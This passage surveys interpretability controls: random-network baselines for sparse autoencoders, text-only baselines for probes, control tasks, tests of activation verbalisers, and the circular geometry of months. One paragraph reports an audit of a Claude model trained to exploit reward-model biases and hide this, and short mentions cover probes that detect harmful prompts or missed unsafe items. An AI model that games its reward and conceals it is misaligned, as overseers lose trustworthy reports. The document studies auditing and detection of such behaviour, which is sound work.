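The scores don't show that some of the example latents detect a spelling while their automatic explanations describe a concept. In the network with random weights and random embeddings, one latent's strongest examples were all the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another latent responded to "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen,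 and its explanation mentioned religion and technology.

Heap and colleagues measure how narrowly a latent responds by its token entropy. They add up the latent's activation on each token across its strongest examples, then compute the entropy, in bits, of the tokens' shares of the total. A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

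In the trained networks, average entropy rose with depth, as it should if later layers represent broader ideas. In the random networks, it tended to stay low. The noise version had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. A latent that responds to unrelated tokens also has high entropy.

The entropy is more useful together with the explanation score. In random networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse explanations. The trained network also had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations, and these latents distinguish it from the random networks. An average over 100 latents hides them because both kinds of network have many single-token latents.

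Token entropy can underrate a trained network, though. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes latents that respond to a token only in a certain context, such as "the" in mathematical text. One SAE in the paper had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Each would have a token entropy near zero, even though recognising the context may take a lot of computation.

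### Cases where the control separates trained from random

*Towards Monosemanticity* had already used a random network as a control. The paper mainly studies a one-layer language model, which the researchers randomised by shuffling the entries of each trained weight matrix, keeping the distribution of weights the same. The SAE on the shuffled network found many single-token latents, including ones for "span", "file" and the full stop. It also found latents that the researchers couldn't interpret, which responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. The researchers concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

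The people who reached that conclusion by inspecting the latents knew which network was random, although they published the latents so that readers could inspect them too. According to Heap and colleagues, automatic scores also separated the two networks well in this work. Their own results are partly consistent with this, since the random versions of their smallest models, at 70 million parameters, scored relatively low. The gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew.

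One possible reason is the number of latents. The SAE for the smallest Pythia has 32,768, fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, while the SAE for the largest has about five per token, easily enough for each common token to have its own. But that can't be the whole explanation, because scores on the 160-million-parameter model stayed stable as the SAE grew from 12,288 to 98,304 latents.

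SAE researchers who replied to the paper mostly blamed the evaluation. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one commenter bet strongly that well-trained SAE latents on random networks are much worse than those on real ones. Another pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to explain and that all the latents sampled from the random network were single-token. This agrees with the paper's entropy results.

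The same commenter said that an SAE on a random network would not find a latent that tracks position in the text, but didn't report a test. This claim seems less certain. Attention in a random network averages over more tokens later in a text, so the network's activations may well vary with position.

The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its current title identifies the metrics as the problem. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random network contains.

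The clearest separation between trained and untrained networks comes from chess. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers that model board games. According to Heap and colleagues, the SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from their own finding to the data. In language, a concept may appear only rarely and coincide with particular words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

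The choice of test probably matters too. Whether a knight stands on f3 often depends on a move made long before the current one, so a latent that responds to a single token can't reliably indicate it. A random network therefore scores much lower on a test of known board properties than on a test that accepts any pattern someone can describe.

Even a clear difference from a random network doesn't show that the trained network uses the structure. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which decompose activations are likely to find features of the activations and miss the features that the model's computations use. Bricken and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that an SAE is trained without information about what the rest of the network does with a latent, so if a latent's effects on the output match its explanation, that match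 must come from the model.

They tested this by switching latents off, by fixing them at a high value while the model wrote text, and by checking which next tokens each latent promotes. Switching off a latent for DNA sequences made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. In the third test, another language model had to identify the promoted tokens using an explanation based only on when the latent was active. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary neurons and 50% for guessing. A random network is unlikely to pass such tests, because its later layers have not learned to use the activations.

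### Random parts in the tool

Comparison with an untrained network tests whether the structure comes from training, but not how much of a score comes from the tool. To test that, a researcher keeps the trained network and randomises part of the tool. For projections, a t-SNE map of pure noise shows what structure t-SNE can produce on its own.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, with baselines that are partly random. In one baseline, the decoder was frozen at random directions. In another, the encoder was frozen, so random weights determined which texts activated each latent. In the third, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The rest of each SAE was trained as usual.

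In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Probing means predicting a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single best latent. Editing means changing latents so that, for instance, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

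The full results for one SAE design show that the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

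No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across all settings with repeated runs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. On another model, Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527. The editing test can therefore hardly distinguish a good SAE from a useless one on that model. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.72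 is much better.

The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained SAE on editing, but it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature's direction lying within its reach is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out a close match, but a partial one is easy. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature's direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The direction

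$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with $r$, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The SAE can therefore learn a good deal about the feature without breaking the constraint. With the limit tightened to 0.95, the largest such cosine is 0.31, and editing fell only to 0.68. Editing therefore doesn't depend on a very close match either.

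Both decoder baselines also keep a fully trainable encoder. Explanation and probing scores depend on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the stricter test for those scores. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had explanation scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance, as the two-input example would suggest, because it is a wide random layer on top of trained activations, and a few of its 73,728 latents will track a concept by luck.

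A separate experiment, in which the true features were known, supports the paper's broader point that an SAE can score well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, and recommend running all three baselines with several seeds and reading each score separately.

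Random labels can test an analysis in a similar way. After a prominent paper reported that categories form regular geometric shapes in a language model's embedding space, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that random concepts form the same shapes. High-dimensional geometry probably explains much of this, since any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, whatever they represent.

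## Text-only controls for language models

A language model receives text as a list of integers, each the index of a token in the vocabulary. The numbering is arbitrary, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may have nothing in common. To turn a token into a vector without adding information, you write a 1 at the token's index and a 0 everywhere else. The squared distance between any two different tokens is then 2, so "Monday" is as far from "Tuesday" as from "carburettor".

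This makes the strict input control almost useless for single words. The raw vectors can't show any groups, so any map of a hidden layer that groups the weekdays shows more structure than they do. The embeddings that enter the first layer have a useful geometry, but training has already shaped it. Text therefore has no obvious counterpart to pixels, so researchers use several different controls instead.

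### Four text controls

| Control | What it receives | If it matches the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that… |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | The one token at the probed position | the layer uses context |
| Word counts | How often each word occurs in the text | the layer uses word order |
| Static embeddings | One fixed vector per word, the same in every sentence | the layer combines the meanings of words |
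| Separate reader | The whole text, given to another language model | the activations hold anything that the text doesn't reveal |

Many of the readable latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks would fail the token-identity control, because each responded to a single token. Word counts can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Static embeddings can't either, but they let a classifier trained on examples containing "angry" generalise to "furious".

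Most word-count controls use TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight. In its simplest form, it multiplies a word's count by $\log(n/n_w)$, where $n$ is the number of texts and $n_w$ the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs in ten gets a factor of 4.6, and one that occurs in all of them gets 0. A logistic regression then learns one coefficient per word.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares several of these controls for probes that sort descriptions into ten emotions. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%. TF-IDF reached 54.6%, a probe on the model's token embeddings reached 54.5%, and the best probe on layer 11 reached 63.6%. The layer 11 probe therefore beats guessing by 53.6 points but TF-IDF by only 9, so word counts account for about 83% of its advantage over guessing.

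The strength of a text control depends on its design, so it makes sense to try several and keep the best. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried single words, single words together with pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and the prompt's length alone. The character sequences did best. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

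Giving the text to a separate model is the most demanding control, but that model's failures are hard to interpret. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used BERT on the text as a baseline for probes that predict whether a larger model's reasoning will succeed. If BERT does worse, the larger model's activations may contain something special, or BERT may be worse at reading the text. As with usable information, the result depends on which model reads the text.

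### Where activations beat word counts

Activations seem to add little when the task is detecting malicious prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only word statistics, on the same data as activation probes. With single words and word pairs as input, their accuracy was 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, which is comparable to the probes. Harmful prompts in these datasets apparently use different words from harmless ones, so a probe can succeed by detecting those words.

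For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the gap between the text-only control and the probe depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) measures classifiers by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. TF-IDF on the responses scored 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe, and 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama, 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe.

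Probes on activations do better than text-only classifiers when the words are a poor guide to the label. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF scored 0.83 on sentiment and a probe 0.97, since word counts don't capture that "not bad" is praise. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences and for those based on sentence embeddings from a separate network. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes and a word-count classifier on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets, where the word-count classifier did significantly worse.

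They also do better when the property concerns the model more than the text. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) looked for unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, a text control caught between 7% and 56% of them, and a probe on the classifier's internal state caught between 29% and 81%. The probe led by at least 21.6 points in every combination. This is plausible because two classifiers can make different mistakes on the same text.

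When a model reasons in writing, the text control has to cover everything the model has processed, including that reasoning. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) classified the steps in a model's written reasoning, and probes beat the best classifier based on word counts by 0.041 to 0.097 in AUROC. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes for a model's decision to intervene did only slightly better than TF-IDF before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. By then the model had also written out its reasoning, so if the TF-IDF classifier was given only the original prompt, some of the probes' advantage may come from the additional text.

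A probe on activations can also score lower than a text-only control. *Before the Choice* (2026) tried to decode a continuation that a model had not chosen. A control that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice scored 0.195, while the probe scored 0.020. The paper warns against concluding that the model does not represent the unchosen continuation, because an earlier version of the probe could not respond to changes in the labels.

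### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can memorise a label for every word. A probe that tags each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on may be using grammatical information in the activations, or it may be identifying the word and outputting that word's usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise a label for each word. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, roughly in proportion to how common each tag is. "Dog" might always be labelled a preposition, for example, and "ran" an adjective. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only learn them by identifying the word a vector belongs to and memorising that word's label. It has to guess the labels of words that weren't in its training data.

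*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. Probes on the first layer of ELMo, the language network from the conditional-probing experiment, varied widely in selectivity even when they were about equally accurate.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
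| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. It uses its extra capacity almost entirely to memorise, so the linear probe's result is better evidence of what ELMo encodes.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which may explain its higher accuracy. This agrees with the conditional-probing result for the same two layers.

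A control task doesn't replace a text control. Static embeddings place many nouns near other nouns, so a linear probe trained on them could predict real part-of-speech tags well and random tags badly. The probe would then have high selectivity even though it had no access to context.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the best.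 Any probe needs the word's identity to learn the random labels, and the representation supplies it, so the control score reflects the representation as well as the probe.

The method extends to shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will help the model when transplanted into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

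### Descriptions of activations

Some recent tools replace the probe with a second language model, called a verbaliser, that receives activations from a target model and describes them in ordinary language. Activations usually contain enough information to recover much of the prompt, so even a fluent, correct description may be about the prompt rather than the target's internal workings.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran the missing control by giving the same language model the prompt and the question as text, with no activations. The benchmark asks for facts about something in the prompt, such as the currency of the United States. They tested two methods: Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the verbaliser to answer questions about all of a layer's activations, and Patchscopes, which inserts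 a single activation into a model without that training.

| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT scored higher in some categories, including athletes' sports on Llama (0.84 against 0.76). This may be partly because it learned in training to answer briefly, and the scoring covered only the first 20 tokens.

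A second experiment showed that the verbaliser could be reading the prompt. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct text from layer 15 activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, whose average accuracy was again 0.64. The activations therefore contained enough of the text to answer the questions without the target's own knowledge.

This benchmark therefore can't show whether a verbaliser reads the target's knowledge or only the prompt. A useful test needs a fact that the target has learned and the prompt doesn't mention. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. They made one version in which the attributes suited the names, one in which they shuffled the attributes, and one in which they made up both the names and the attributes.

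| Accuracy on country | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Everything invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, LIT is twice as accurate as the text control, apparently because it guessed countries from names, not because it read the target's private knowledge. In the second row, where names were no longer a clue to countries, LIT did no better than the text control. When it read activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

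A verbaliser can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the target's. Li and colleagues trained a verbaliser on the invented facts and gave it activations from a target that had never seen them. LIT still named the right favourite food 45% of the time, compared with 25% when the target had learned the facts too. With up to ten foods to choose from, guessing can explain only part of the 45%. The verbaliser must have recognised the name from the activations and supplied the food itself.

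The zeros in the third row may have occurred because the activations contained little of the relevant information, rather than because verbalisers can't read private knowledge. A model can store a fact in its weights without representing it in its activations for a given prompt. On a larger set of invented people, linear probes on the target's activations got only 18% to 38% of the attributes right. A fair test therefore also has to confirm that the fact is in the activations and that the verbaliser doesn't already know it.

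*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) with two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The first part turns a single activation into a passage of text, and the second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. Initial training on summaries of the text leading up to each activation was enough for the second part to explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

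Accurate rebuilding doesn't require private information, because quotes from the prompt would also help, and NLA descriptions sometimes contain them. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't include all of a long prompt. Descriptions also contain false details about the prompt quite often, though these usually fit its theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all five of their accuracy tests. They use the tests to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that NLAs reveal more than the text.

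Their audit of a model with a hidden motive is closer to a fair test. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide this. The NLA's descriptions mentioned reward-model bias, and sometimes the Oxford study, even for generic prompts that hinted at neither. Automated auditors with an NLA could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without the training data.

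The text control can't explain that result, but the verbaliser's own knowledge might. Although the NLA's training data left out the Oxford documents, the NLA started as a copy of the model that had learned them. However, an NLA at a later layer, which presumably started from the same weights, mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so the descriptions depend at least partly on the activations. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku would be a more direct check.

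Another way to separate text from activations is to vary the text near the probed position. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) did this with a model deciding whether to walk or drive. When only "walk" appeared nearby, the verbaliser answered "walk" in 12 of 13 cases, so it was probably sensitive to the words. Both words appeared in 81% of cases, including six runs in which the model finally chose to drive. In each of those runs, the verbaliser mostly answered "walk". Nearby words don't predict that, but with so few runs it is hard to know whether the model had leaned towards walking.

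### Months and weekdays in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, as do those for the twelve months. The researchers found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar latents of sparse autoencoders.

They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. The researchers moved a day's activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 weekday and 10 month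 questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

The circle easily passes an input control, since neither the raw tokens nor a prompt that mentions only Monday contains the order of the week. Random embeddings wouldn't put the days in order either, so the circle is learned by the definitions used so far.

Its source may still be very simple. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from word co-occurrence. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$. Their measure of association is

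$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Embedding methods such as word2vec learn, in effect, the strongest eigenvectors of this table.

Now suppose that the association between two months depends only on the number of months $k$ between them, so that $M_{ij} = m(k)$ with $m(k) = m(-k)$. Multiplying the table by a cosine wave over the year gives

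$$\sum_k m(k)\cos\frac{2\pi(j+k)}{12} = \Big[\sum_k m(k)\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},$$

because the sine terms cancel in pairs. The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the sine wave is another with the same eigenvalue. With these two as axes, month $j$ lies at $(\cos 2\pi j/12,\ \sin 2\pi j/12)$, which is a point on a circle. If association fades smoothly with distance in time, these slow waves are the strongest, and PCA shows them first.

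In a small example with the four seasons, each season has an association $M_{ij}$ of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. The squared distance between two seasons is $1 + 1 - 2M_{ij}$, which is 1 for neighbours and 2 for opposites. The seasons therefore lie in order at the corners of a unit square.

Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia show the predicted circle of months, and so do language models. Karkada and colleagues also removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia table, excluding "May" because it has other meanings. The circle survived in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. Other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words were not. The same theory explains why linear probes can decode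 dates and map coordinates from activations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies a related case, an autoencoder trained on 1.6 million passages, each represented only by which words occur in it. Karkada and colleagues report that this kind of network also learns circles for the months.

The circle is good evidence that training taught the model something about the calendar, because neither the prompt nor an untrained network contains it. But a table of word pairs gives the same picture, so the circle is poor evidence that the model understands how the calendar works. The right control for that claim is a set of static embeddings trained on similar text. The theory doesn't cover everything in a language model, however. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular in deeper layers, and a static embedding can't adjust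 to context in this way.

The circle is also a poor guide to how one model calculates. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they transplanted activations from the month question into a plain sum, the model tended to output 14. A transplant in the other direction, from "6+8=", made it answer "February". The addition happens around layer 18, but a circle for the answer can't be read reliably at that position until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because moving a point around the circle changes which month goes into the sum and doesn't require the model to rotate anything.

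Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with a control. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and control phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.
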